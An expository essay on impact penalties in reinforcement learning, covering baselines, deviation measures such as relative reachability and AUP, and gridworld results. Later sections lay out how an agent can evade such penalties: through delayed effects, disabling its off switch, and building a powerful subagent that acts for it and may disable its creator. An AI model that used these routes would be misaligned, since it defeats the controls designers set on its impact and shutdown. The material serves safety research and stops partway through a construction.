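# How an agent can evade impact penalties measured against a baseline: subagents, delayed effects and altered counterfactuals

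## Impact penalties and the baselines they use

An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an agent's reward to discourage it from changing the world more than its task requires. It is used in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A reward for carrying a box across a room doesn't account for a vase in the way, and designers can't list in advance everything a capable agent might break. An impact penalty avoids the need for such a list by comparing the current state of the world with a reference condition, called the baseline, and lowering the reward according to the size of the difference.

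Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed impact penalties for very powerful AI systems. An agent whose only goal is to make paperclips might turn the planet over to paperclip production. With a working impact penalty, it would make a few more paperclips and leave the rest of the planet alone. Researchers still use this approach. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes research on side effects as penalising departures from a baseline, often one in which the agent takes no action. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes a penalty of this kind in a design for agents that let people switch them off, and ranks it above the task.

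### States, actions and values

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, each a complete description of the world at one moment; a set of actions; the probability of each next state given the current state and action; and a reward function, which assigns a number to each state-action pair. Time runs in steps, and an episode is one run from a starting state to an end. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

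The noop, written ∅, is the action of doing nothing. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) assume that the noop has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step.

Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 three steps away is worth 0.9³ = 0.729 now. The V-value of a state, V(s), is the highest total discounted reward the agent can expect from that state onward if it acts optimally for a given reward function. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the same quantity with the first action fixed as a, so V(s) is the largest Q-value at s. Both values describe what the agent could get if it tried, so an agent that pursues only paperclips still has a V-value for a reward function about stamps. Several impact penalties use only such hypothetical values.

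### The general formula

At each step t the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the reward for the agent's task, s is the actual state and s′ is the baseline state. The deviation measure d expresses the difference between the two states as a number, and β sets the weight of that number. In two examples from Krakovna and colleagues, the penalty should outweigh the gain when a robot could save a second or two by walking through a vase, but the reward for cooking an omelette should outweigh the penalty for breaking eggs.

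If the task reward has no upper limit, a large enough gain can outweigh any amount of damage. Armstrong and Levinstein write the formula as U = u − μR, and for this reason they bound the task term u but not the penalty R.

Any baseline can be combined with any deviation measure. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) treats the baseline, the deviation measure and the penalty's weight as the three decisions a designer has to make. Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations in gridworlds, where an agent moves one square at a time on a grid, and traced some of the bad behaviour to the baseline and some to the measure. But the two interact. A post summarising these experiments, *designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, describes the deviation measure as a filter on the properties of the baseline.

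### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, s′ₜ = s₀, so the penalty compares the current state of the world with its state when the agent began. This works when only the agent changes the world. Otherwise, the penalty gives the agent a reason to prevent changes it should leave alone, a fault known as interference.

Krakovna and colleagues simulated a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant to show this. A dish moves one square along the belt after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats it at the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and knocking the dish off the belt doesn't change how fast it can get there. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it, so the penalty for deviating from the starting state rises. The agent can avoid this increase by taking the sushi off the belt. With the starting-state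 baseline, agents using two of the deviation measures described below (relative reachability and attainable utility) did so and scored 0 on a scale where 1 is ideal. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

The initial inaction baseline removes the problem. Its s′ₜ is the state the world would be in at time t had the agent done nothing since the start of the episode. The person eats the sushi in that counterfactual too, so the meal adds nothing to the difference between the two states. Armstrong and Levinstein use a similar baseline, the world in which the agent was never successfully turned on. So that this could actually happen, they imagine the start signal running along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. All the penalties that Krakovna and colleagues tried with the initial inaction baseline came close to the ideal score on the sushi belt.

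The initial inaction baseline also has a fault, which a second conveyor belt experiment shows. The belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase is a deviation from the baseline, and the agent is penalized for it at every step. If the deviation is d and n steps remain, standing still adds a penalty of β · d · n. If the agent instead puts the vase back on the belt, the penalty stops once the vase breaks, and the agent keeps its 50 points. This behavior is called offsetting, which means undoing an effect of one's own earlier action to return to the baseline. Under the initial inaction baseline, every penalty in the experiment that applied to changes in both directions produced offsetting. Penalties that applied only to irreversible losses did not, because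 lifting a vase off a belt is reversible and so left no penalty to offset.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to deal with this. The baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing in the previous state sₜ₋₁ instead of taking its last action. The agent is penalized for lifting the vase off the belt only at the step when it does so. At the next step, the vase would stay off the belt if the agent did nothing, so leaving it there adds no penalty, while putting it back would be a new deviation with a new penalty. All the penalties that Krakovna and colleagues tested with this baseline avoided both interference and offsetting.

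Under the stepwise baseline, the penalty for the noop is always zero because the actual state and the baseline are identical. Turner and colleagues present this as a merit, and it is one for an agent acting alone. But an agent that sets an intact vase down on the belt has changed very little by the next step, even if the vase breaks later. Implementations therefore often supplement the baseline by comparing inaction rollouts, the predicted sequences of states if the agent does nothing from then on.

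Neither inaction baseline is guaranteed to describe a harmless world. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a highway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash. The baseline then includes every collision the agent would cause by letting go of the wheel.

### Ways to measure the deviation

An obvious measure is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Reach(x; y) is the largest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps from state x to state y. It is 1 when the agent is already at y and 0 when y is out of reach. The unreachability measure is 1 − Reach(sₜ; s′ₜ). Its weakness is that it reaches its maximum of 1 after the first irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no larger penalty for breaking a hundred.

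Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed instead, takes every state in turn and asks whether it has become harder to reach:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = the average, over all states y, of max(Reach(s′ₜ; y) − Reach(sₜ; y), 0)

Under relative reachability, breaking the hundredth vase adds to the penalty because it makes more states unreachable. In one test, a box blocked the way to the goal. The agent could push the box down into a corner, from which it could never recover it, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right. Either push made the exact original state unreachable, because the agent ended up on the other side of the box, so the unreachability penalty was at its maximum for both. Relative reachability penalized the push into the corner more, and the agent took the longer route.

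Turner and colleagues start from a wider notion of what an agent can lose or gain. Their penalty uses a set of auxiliary rewards, reward functions that serve only to measure impact and play no part in directing the agent. The attainable utility for an auxiliary reward is the most expected reward the agent could get under it if it switched to maximising it, in other words a V-value or Q-value. Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, charges for changes in these quantities:

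Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The sum runs over the auxiliary rewards. The comparison with ∅ at the current state builds the stepwise baseline into the formula. To keep the units of the auxiliary rewards from mattering, Turner and colleagues divide by Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅), the total the agent could attain after one idle step, and the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

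where R is the task reward and λ plays the part of β. The auxiliary rewards need not resemble anything people want. Turner and colleagues drew theirs at random, and as few as five were enough to produce cautious behaviour in a gridworld. Their explanation is that the abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together, so that protecting arbitrary ones protects the important ones as well. The explanation fits their results, but the results come from very small worlds.

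The oldest of the three main proposals measures changes in the world directly. Twenty billion questions, from Armstrong and Levinstein, describes the world by a huge number of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The agent is penalized for any shift in these variables that it expects its own activity to cause. Armstrong and Levinstein originally compared the probabilities of whole combinations of values with the agent on and with it off. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* uses a simpler form, the difference in the expected value of each variable. The hope is that, with millions or billions of variables, no agent can gain great power without disturbing some of them. Armstrong and Levinstein add that an agent which had already taken control of the world could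 set the variables to whatever values it liked, so the penalty has to stop the agent's expansion before that point.

### Losing power and gaining it

Relative reachability and AUP share a form. Each takes some collection of values Vₓ, compares the baseline with the current state, applies a function f and adds up the results with weights:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = Σₓ wₓ · f(Vₓ(s′ₜ) − Vₓ(sₜ))

With f(z) = max(z, 0), the penalty applies only to decreases, as in relative reachability. With f(z) = |z|, it applies to all changes, as in AUP. With the remaining option, f(z) = max(−z, 0), it applies only to increases. These increases are excess power, the amount by which attainable utility in the current state exceeds that in the baseline. *Subagents and impact measures* describes the contrast as penalising the agent for having too little power versus penalising it for having too much.

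Turner and colleagues justify penalizing an agent for becoming more able by describing an agent that expects people to shut it down unless it acts to prevent this. Shutdown would reduce its attainable utilities to nothing, so hiding from its operators raises them relative to doing nothing, and a penalty only on decreases would not discourage hiding. Krakovna and colleagues found this pattern in a gridworld with an off switch. Under the initial inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch when relative reachability and attainable utility penalized only decreases, but not when they penalized all changes. The result did not carry over to a second gridworld, where interruption left the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. Penalizing all changes also hinders improvements that people would welcome.

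The following example adapts the coloured buttons of *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. A robot stands in a corridor with a red button four squares to its left and a green button two squares to its right. One auxiliary reward gives 1 the first time the robot stands on red, the other gives 1 the first time it stands on green, and γ is 0.9. If the robot idles for one step and then heads for red, it arrives after five steps, so Q for red is 0.9⁵ = 0.590. If it idles and then heads for green, it arrives after three steps, so Q for green is 0.9³ = 0.729. Instead of idling, the robot could take a step towards red, shove a crate so that it permanently blocks the way to green, or climb onto a cart that then carries it two squares per step.

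| Action | Q, red | Q, green | Decreases | Increases | All changes (AUP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noop ∅ | 0.590 | 0.729 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step towards red | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0.073 | 0.066 | 0.139 |
| Shove the crate | 0.590 | 0 | 0.729 | 0 | 0.729 |
| Climb onto the cart | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0 | 0.220 | 0.220 |

The scale is 0.590 + 0.729 = 1.319. With λ at 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, the robot's reward falls by 0.07 for the step, 0.11 for the cart and 0.37 for the crate. A penalty only on decreases would not apply to the cart, and a penalty only on increases would not apply to blocking the green button.

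The penalties also depend on the discount factor. At γ = 0.996, which Turner and colleagues used, the penalty is about 0.003 for the same step and still 0.34 for the crate, so the robot can walk about but is still discouraged from being careless. But the penalty for the cart is now only 0.004, because greater speed adds little value when the agent barely discounts future reward.

### Whose power the penalty measures

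Every number in the table concerns this robot. The Q-values assume that the robot itself sets off for the buttons, and Reach takes the best of the agent's own policies. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, call measures indexical if they depend on what one particular agent could do. Twenty billion questions is non-indexical. If the Shanghai index falls because of trades the agent set in motion, the penalty is the same whether the agent placed them itself or a subagent did (a system that the agent builds or programs and that then acts on its own). Under AUP, the penalty can differ between the two cases. If a cart drove off by itself and the robot could neither steer it nor call it back, both of the robot's Q-values might be unchanged.

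That would be a case of evasion. An agent evades an impact penalty when the measured difference d stays small even though the agent's actual effect on the world is large, or the agent and whatever it has built together have a lot of power over the world. The faults on the two conveyor belts are different, because an agent that interferes or offsets really does bring the world closer to the baseline, although nobody wanted it to. An agent also isn't evading the penalty if it incurs it in full because the task reward is worth more.

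## Effects that arrive after the comparison

Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the effects of actions before the agent's latest one appear on both sides of the comparison, so an effect that takes several steps to arrive may never add to the penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a conveyor belt. The agent puts an intact vase on the belt, and the vase breaks two steps later. In the table below, V is 1 if the agent can still end up with an intact vase and 0 otherwise. To keep the numbers simple, V doesn't include the time it takes to fetch the vase.

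| Step | Action | Actual state | Stepwise baseline | Difference in V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put the vase on the belt | On the belt, intact | In hand, intact | 0 |
| 2 | ∅ | On the belt, intact | On the belt, intact | 0 |
| 3 | ∅ | Broken | Broken | 0 |

The agent has broken a vase without being penalized. At step 1 V hasn't fallen, because the agent could still lift the vase off again. At step 3 V falls to 0, but it does so in the baseline as well. With the initial inaction baseline, the difference would be 1 from step 3 onward.

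*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a vase dropped from a high-rise building. The vase is still intact at the next step, and by the time it hits the ground, the breakage is part of the baseline. A one-step comparison misses the breakage if the deviation measure looks only at the vase's present condition. Relative reachability and AUP depend on what the agent could still bring about, so if the agent can't catch the falling vase, they detect the loss as soon as it lets go. The delayed effects they miss are the ones the agent could still stop at the next step but doesn't.

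### Comparing inaction rollouts

The usual fix is to compare inaction rollouts. After each action, the agent uses a model of its environment to predict what would happen if it did nothing further, starting once from the actual state and once from the baseline state. The vase travels along the belt and breaks in the first rollout but stays in the agent's hand in the second.

Turner and colleagues compare these two inaction rollouts at a single future time:

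Penalty = Σᵢ |Vᵢ(sₜ₊ₙ) − Vᵢ(s′ₜ₊ₙ)|

Here sₜ₊ₙ and s′ₜ₊ₙ are the states reached after n noops from the actual state and the baseline state, respectively. In the experiments, the rollouts ended at time step 9.

Their example of why this matters is an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within the first two steps. The only auxiliary reward pays 1 for each step on which the agent is running. If the agent disables the switch at once, its Q-value is 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at γ = 0.996. If it idles for one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, and Turner and colleagues put the Q-value only 1 lower. Dividing this difference by the scale and multiplying by λ = 0.67 gives a penalty of about 0.003 for disabling the switch. In a longer rollout, the idle agent has been shut down before the comparison, so its Q-value is 0. The difference is then 250, and the same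 scaling gives a penalty of about 0.67.

Krakovna and colleagues compare the rollouts at every future time and give later times less weight. They replace each V in the deviation measure with a rollout value:

RV(s) = (1 − γ) Σₖ γᵏ V(sₖ), for k = 0, 1, 2, …

Here sₖ is the state reached from s after k noops. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights sum to 1. At γ = 0.9 they are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on. In the belt example, V stays at 1 throughout the baseline rollout, so RV(s′) = 1. In the rollout from the actual state, V is 1 at k = 0 and k = 1, then 0 from k = 2 onward, so RV(s) = 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19. The agent is penalized by the difference, 0.81, when it puts the vase on the belt.

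The penalty for a permanent loss of 1 that begins k steps later is γᵏ. The table compares this with a single check after nine steps.

| Loss begins after | Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | Discounted sum, γ = 0.99 | Single check after 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 0.81 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 10 steps | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 50 steps | 0.005 | 0.61 | 0 |

A loss begins here when the agent can no longer prevent it. If the belt is so long that the agent could still rescue the vase when the single check happens, the agent gets no penalty for the vase, even if it is certain to break afterward. A single check also misses a loss that ends before the check. If V falls by 1 after two steps and recovers after six, the discounted sum gives 0.81 − 0.53 = 0.28, while the check after nine steps gives 0.

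Both methods therefore penalize slow damage less than fast damage. If a side effect would bring the agent a gain g in task reward, β · γᵏ has to be greater than g to deter the agent. With γ = 0.9 and a delay of k = 50 steps, β has to be more than 194 times g, and a weight that large would also stop the agent from doing ordinary things with small immediate effects. An agent that could use either a short belt or a long one would have a reason to use the long one. A higher γ only means that the agent needs a longer delay. At γ = 0.99, γᵏ is 0.007 for a loss 500 steps away. A subagent's later work is also a delayed effect, but whether a rollout registers it depends on what the subagent does while the agent that made it is idle.

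The recursive formula for RV that Krakovna and colleagues print also contains an error. They print RV(s) = (1 − γ)(V(s) + γ RV(I(s))), where I(s) is the state after one noop, but the version that matches their sum is RV(s) = (1 − γ)V(s) + γ RV(I(s)). At γ = 0.9, the extra factor of 1 − γ would make the weight of the next step ten times too small and the weight of the step after that a hundred times too small. Anyone who implemented the printed formula would miss most of the delayed effects that rollouts are meant to catch.

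Looking further ahead can lead to large penalties for harmless actions. Lindner and colleagues point out that in a chaotic environment almost any action leads to a different future from inaction, down to the weather, so every action incurs a large penalty. Either the agent does nothing, or the designer lowers the penalty's weight until it permits harmful effects along with trivial ones. Better prediction makes this worse, because the agent foresees more of the differences. A poor model lets the agent avoid penalties, because effects that the model doesn't predict aren't penalized.

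Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two particular sequences, so that disturbances unrelated to the agent average out, but they knew of no implementation. Krakovna and colleagues had argued against averages in 2020. In their example, a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent should not interfere with the person on those occasions and should not break the vase on the others, so the baseline has to be what would have happened on that particular occasion. Krakovna and colleagues concede that it is unclear how to compute such a baseline outside a simulator.

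### Harm the agent has already paid for

Rollouts deal with the vase on the belt, at least when the belt is short. The 2020 paper also contains an example that they don't deal with. An agent at home has the task of going to the store, and it has to open the front door to leave. If the door stays open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. If the agent closes the door behind it, the vase survives. Krakovna and colleagues write this out as a Markov decision process with six states. If we count only the vase, set γ to 0.9 and let the wind take one step, the penalties before weighting by β are these:

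| What the agent does | Stepwise with rollouts, decreases only | Stepwise with rollouts, all changes | Initial inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the door and leaves it open | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 at every step once the vase is broken |
| Opens the door, then closes it | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0 |

Opening the door incurs a penalty of 0.9 because the vase breaks one step later in the rollout. Once the agent is outside, inaction leads to a broken vase, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. Closing the door saves the vase but doesn't remove the earlier penalty, and a measure that penalizes all changes counts the saved vase as a new deviation of 1. In the initial inaction baseline, the agent is still at home with the door shut and the vase intact, so this baseline gives the agent a reason to close the door.

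The same problem is more serious in an example with a red light. The agent's task is to drive along a straight road from A to B, and further along a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. The agent has to accelerate to get going, and after that the noop keeps the car moving at a constant speed. When the agent accelerates, the car hits the pedestrian in the rollout, so the agent is penalized for the collision before it happens. Hitting the pedestrian is then the default outcome, so the agent gets no further penalty for driving on, while braking would be a departure from the default.

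Changing the weight β doesn't help. Let g be the gain from reaching B, and suppose that after k steps the car can no longer stop in time. The penalty for setting off is β · γᵏ, whether or not the agent brakes later. If this penalty is more than g, the agent never leaves A. If it is less, the agent sets off and has no reason to stop at the light. An agent could also deliberately arrange what its own inaction would lead to, but at the red light ordinary driving does this without any such intent.

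A measure that penalizes all changes can repeatedly penalize an agent for safely steering a car along a winding road. At almost any moment, letting go of the wheel would lead to a crash. If the car would crash after two steps of inaction, a turn of the wheel now might delay the crash until the fifth step. For an auxiliary reward that requires an intact car, the rollout value is then 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 without the turn and 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41 with it, so the turn incurs a penalty of 0.22. The agent has to turn again at each bend, and after twenty such bends the penalties total 4.4 before weighting, although the agent has only kept the car on the road. A measure that penalizes only decreases avoids this particular problem, because steering raises the rollout value.

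Damage can also go unpenalized on the same road. Krakovna and colleagues observe that an agent driving along it wouldn't incur a penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since inaction would end in a crash anyway. This is true if the penalty is measured once, after the crash would have happened. With the discounted sum and a crash two steps away, the penalty for the spill is 0.19 instead of 1. Following the road would be a better default than letting go of the wheel, but Krakovna and colleagues note that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task.

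Lindner and colleagues have a more general objection to filling the rollout with noops. An agent that jumps would be unable to prepare for its landing in the rollout, so the penalty covers a fall that the agent never intends to have. They propose rollouts that follow some other policy, such as the agent's current one. In the door example this would help at first, because an agent that plans to close the door would receive no penalty for opening it. But once the agent is outside, leaving the door open still incurs no penalty under the stepwise baseline, and closing it takes time. The agent would then have a reason to abandon the plan that let it open the door without a penalty.

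### The trade-off with offsetting

Closing the door is a form of offsetting. The stepwise baseline removes the agent's incentive to undo any of its effects, so the agent has no incentive to put a rescued vase back on the belt, but it also has none to undo a harmful effect before the harm happens. A designer who wants the agent to stop such harm has to let it offset some effects while keeping it from offsetting those that should stand, such as the vase's rescue.

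Krakovna and colleagues and Lindner and colleagues both use the task to decide which effects the agent may undo. The agent took the vase off the belt to keep it intact, so it shouldn't undo that effect. It opened the door only to get to the store, so it may close the door afterwards. A baseline of noops contains no information about which effects belong to the task.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend the initial inaction baseline and suggest putting this information in the task reward. The agent would receive a reward at every step on which the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for lifting it off the belt. If the reward is r per step and the deviation penalty is β · d per step, an agent that keeps the vase off the belt receives a net r − β · d per step, while one that puts it back receives 0 per step once the vase breaks. The agent therefore keeps the vase off the belt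 as long as r is greater than β · d. They argue that this doesn't demand too much of designers. A task reward can't list everything the agent should leave alone, but specifying what the agent should do includes specifying which effects are part of the task.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to this remedy:

- A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent pursue the completed state despite harmful side effects there.
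- Many tasks have no completed state. The agent collects rewards at various points along the way.
- An agent that keeps earning after it has finished has a reason to prevent people from switching it off.

The last objection seems the most serious. If the agent were shut down with n steps left, it would lose n(r − β · d), whereas an agent that had already collected a single reward for the task would have no more task reward to lose. Designers could end the episode when the agent finishes the task, but then they would need a rollout at the end to account for effects that arrive later.

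Designers can also keep giving the reward only once and restart the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward. Until the agent reaches the store, the baseline is the house with its door shut, so the agent has a reason to close the door. After the agent is rewarded for rescuing the vase, the new baseline has the vase off the belt, so putting it back would be a deviation. The agent therefore has the right incentive in both examples.

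However, restarting the baseline at each reward only works if rewards are rare. Designers often add small rewards for progress to make learning easier, and each would restart the baseline. With a reward at every step, the result is the stepwise baseline. Effects still on their way at a restart also become part of the new baseline, so the agent has to compare rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode. With γ at 0.9, if the wind knocked over the vase ten steps after the agent's reward, the agent would receive a penalty of 0.35 at the restart and would then have no reason to go back and close the door. An agent that could choose when to collect its reward could start slow damage, collect the reward, and receive only the discounted penalty.

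Lindner and colleagues consider offsetting an unsolved problem. They suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent would be allowed to undo its effects, except those that follow from reaching the goal. The designer would need such a graph and a task with a clear goal. Lindner and colleagues leave open how to extend the approach to other tasks.

### What the gridworld experiments tested

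Krakovna and colleagues trained agents for 10,000 episodes on each level by Q-learning, in which an agent estimates Q-values from its own trials. They averaged the results over 20 runs and scaled them so that 1 is the desired behavior and 0 is the behavior the level was built to expose. The table gives the results for relative reachability with discounting. "Pass" marks results they report without a number.

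| Level | No penalty | Starting state | Initial inaction | Stepwise inaction with rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi on a belt | 0.8 | 0 | near 1 | near 1 |
| Vase on a belt | 0.98 | pass | 0 | pass |
| Box in the way | 0 | near 1 | near 1 | near 1 |
| Off switch | no figure | pass | pass only if all changes count | not run |

These figures are close to best-case because Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty on each level and kept the one with the highest score. The score reflects what the designer really wants, and the agent never sees it. A designer working outside a gridworld wouldn't have such a score for tuning β.

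The first three levels barely test delayed effects. In the box level, nothing moves unless the agent moves it, so RV(s) equals V(s) and rollouts make no difference. On the sushi belt, the person eats the sushi in both rollouts. On the vase belt, the agent could cause a delayed breakage by putting the vase back, but the stepwise baseline gives it no reason to do so even without rollouts. The off switch level does involve a delay that would have tested the discounted sum, but Krakovna and colleagues had no result there for their stepwise version, because their way of computing the rollouts assumed a deterministic environment and this level isn't deterministic.

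Turner and colleagues tested a delay on Correction, their version of the off-switch level. The episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables the switch, and the agent can't reach its goal in that time. Ideally, the agent accepts shutdown. AUP with a one-step comparison disabled the switch unless λ was greater than 1, and with λ that high the agent never finishes an episode by reaching the goal. AUP with rollouts to step 9 did not disable the switch. It was the only one of the seven agents tested to pass all five levels, which also covered boxes, bystanders, offsetting and interference.

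Rollouts weren't the only difference between the two agents. The one-step agent learned by trial and error, while the agent with rollouts planned nine steps ahead using a perfect model of the level. Turner and colleagues attribute the difference in results to the rollouts, and their calculation for the off switch supports this. But the delay was only two steps, well within the rollout. They found that the rollout's length didn't matter as long as it covered the relevant events, but none of their levels let an agent gain by causing harm after the rollout ended.

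The experiments in the 2020 paper don't fill this gap, because none of the levels contained a delayed effect of the kind in the door example, which Krakovna and colleagues worked out only on paper. They gave the agent an extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable, measured against the initial inaction baseline. In a deterministic environment, this produces the same incentives as relative reachability. They tested it on the sushi belt, the box level, a level with a vase in the agent's path, and a puzzle in which the agent collects coins among boxes. When computed exactly, the reward led to no interference on the sushi belt and no side effects on the vase level, the box level or the two-box puzzle. Without it, an agent caused 1, 1 and 2 side effects per episode on those last three. The three-box puzzle was too large for exact computation, but a neural-network approximation reduced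 the side effects there from 3 per episode to about 1.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna said that writing down an environment with delayed effects had given her a better sense of what she meant by the term. She also explained how a gridworld can be misleading. On the sushi belt, the unreachability penalty appears to avoid interference, but only because the agent can never return to the starting state, so the penalty is the same whatever it does. The host, Daniel Filan, still saw an advantage in running code. While preparing for the interview, he had worked out what relative reachability would do in an example of his own, then found that he had missed part of the definition and was completely wrong.

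## Building a subagent without a measured change in power

The agents in these gridworlds had to do everything themselves. An agent that can build a second machine may be able to avoid the penalty by acting through it, because AUP measures only the first agent's attainable utilities. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, worked out the consequences in a series of posts in early 2020. His argument is simplest with the stepwise inaction baseline and no inaction rollouts.

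### The penalty for doing nothing

Since the noop never incurs a penalty under this baseline, an agent that spends m steps building a subagent and does nothing from then on has a total penalty of

Penalty(s₀, a₀) + … + Penalty(sₘ₋₁, aₘ₋₁) + 0 + 0 + …

This sum leaves out everything the subagent does after it is built. The subagent may change the first agent's attainable utilities enormously, but those changes appear in Qᵢ(s, ∅) too, so they cancel in the subtraction. In a comment on Armstrong's post *In theory: does building the subagent have an "impact"?* (2020), a reader asked whether the general problem was that large changes in Qᵢ(s, ∅) carry no penalty. The reply was that only the gap between the chosen action and the noop counts.

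So the only steps that can incur a penalty are the ones that build the subagent. An agent that does a long job itself may incur a penalty at every step. Suppose the job takes 100 steps and building a subagent takes 10. Without discounting, building the subagent incurs a lower total penalty as long as each building step is penalized less than ten times as much as an ordinary step. Armstrong makes the same point against his critics in a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*. He argues that it isn't enough to show that creating a subagent triggers some penalty, because that penalty must also be larger than the one for not creating it.

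Designers still want the penalty for inaction to be zero. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline partly because it guarantees this.

### A corridor with teleporters

Armstrong (2020), in *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, gives an example in which the penalty first works and then fails. A robot stands in a very long corridor and gets a task reward of 1 for pressing a blue button at the far end. It can move one square at a time in any direction, including diagonally, and can handle anything in the eight squares around it. Every three squares, the top wall has an alcove containing a glowing square, set back alternately by one square or two. A robot that reaches a glowing square can teleport anywhere from then on, which makes it very powerful in this small world.

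The designers want the robot to press the button without becoming powerful, so they add one auxiliary reward. The robot receives a large reward Ω if it is ever on a red button, which nobody can reach on foot. The best plan for reaching the red button is to walk to the nearest teleporter, which takes k moves, and then teleport, so the attainable utility is Ωγᵏ⁺¹. This value rises as the robot gets closer to a teleporter.

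Suppose γ = 0.9, Ω = 10, the penalty has a weight of 1, and the robot starts two moves from a teleporter. If it idles for one turn, it can be on the red button after four turns, so its Q-value is 10 × 0.9⁴ = 6.56.

| Action | Turns to red, including this one | Q for red | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noop | 4 | 6.56 | 0 |
| Move along the corridor, still two moves from a teleporter | 4 | 6.56 | 0 |
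| Move one step closer to a teleporter | 3 | 7.29 | 0.73 |
| Move one step further from every teleporter | 5 | 5.90 | 0.66 |
| Fit a part to a subagent | 4 | 6.56 | 0 |

(Armstrong's formulas leave out the discount for the current turn, which would make the two penalties 0.81 and 0.73.)

If the robot moves one step closer and then steps onto the glowing square, the second step adds a penalty of 0.81. The total penalty for learning to teleport is therefore 1.54 before discounting, which is more than the reward for pressing the blue button. Drifting away from the alcoves also incurs a large penalty. The robot therefore zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from the nearest teleporter, and eventually presses the blue button without teleporting, as the designers intended.

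Now suppose the robot can use nearby materials to build a subagent in the square beside it. Building the subagent never changes the robot's quickest way to reach the red button, which is still to walk to the teleporter itself, so every building step has a penalty of 0. When the subagent is finished, the robot does nothing forever. The subagent walks to the teleporter, gains the power to teleport and goes straight to the blue button.

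If the blue button is 30 moves away and the subagent takes 10 turns to build, the subagent reaches the button after 13 turns, the last three being two moves and a teleport. The discounted task reward is 0.9¹³ = 0.254, compared with 0.9³⁰ = 0.042 for walking. Building is better for the robot whenever the walk takes more than three turns longer than the construction. The total penalty is 0, even though the corridor now contains a subagent that can teleport anywhere and is pursuing the robot's task.

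The example assumes that the task reward arrives no matter which robot presses the button. A reader who asked about this was told that if the first robot has to be at the button, the subagent can carry it there, "after suitably crippling it".

The robot doesn't strictly need the noop either. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* uses a form of AUP in which inaction is only a reference point in the calculation, and the agent can't choose it. Under such a rule, Armstrong's robot could step back and forth between two squares that are both two moves from a teleporter. Armstrong also describes ways for the subagent to disable the robot. If the penalty applies only to increases in attainable utility, the subagent can dismantle the robot. If the penalty applies to changes in both directions, the subagent can, before disabling the robot, commit to teleporting to the red button two turns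 after the robot asks. The robot never asks, but asking would take one turn, so the red button is still three turns away, as it was at the start.

The penalty deters Armstrong's robot from using the teleporter itself partly because he leaves out the scaling that Turner and colleagues use. With a single auxiliary reward, that scaling makes Ω cancel, so learning to teleport would incur a penalty of 0.22λ before discounting. At their default of λ = 0.67 that is 0.15, which is too small to stop the robot from doing so. In a corridor of this length, λ would have to be above about 3 to deter it. The subagent still incurs no penalty at any value of λ.

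### The general construction

The corridor might be a special case, since the red button happens to be no easier to reach with a subagent than without one. *In theory* gives a construction meant to work for any set of auxiliary rewards. It assumes, unrealistically, that the agent, A, can create the subagent in a single action, "build". This assumption separates the penalty for having a subagent from the penalty for making one.

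The construction has four premises:

1. A can make its policy visible to the subagent.
2. The subagent can take itself apart.
3. The subagent has a working policy under which no auxiliary reward comes out higher than Qᵢ(s, ∅), the amount A could expect if it idled for one turn and then pursued that reward itself.
4. On the turn after its creation, the subagent follows a fixed rule. If A has switched to maximizing an auxiliary reward, the subagent takes itself apart. Otherwise it adopts its working policy.

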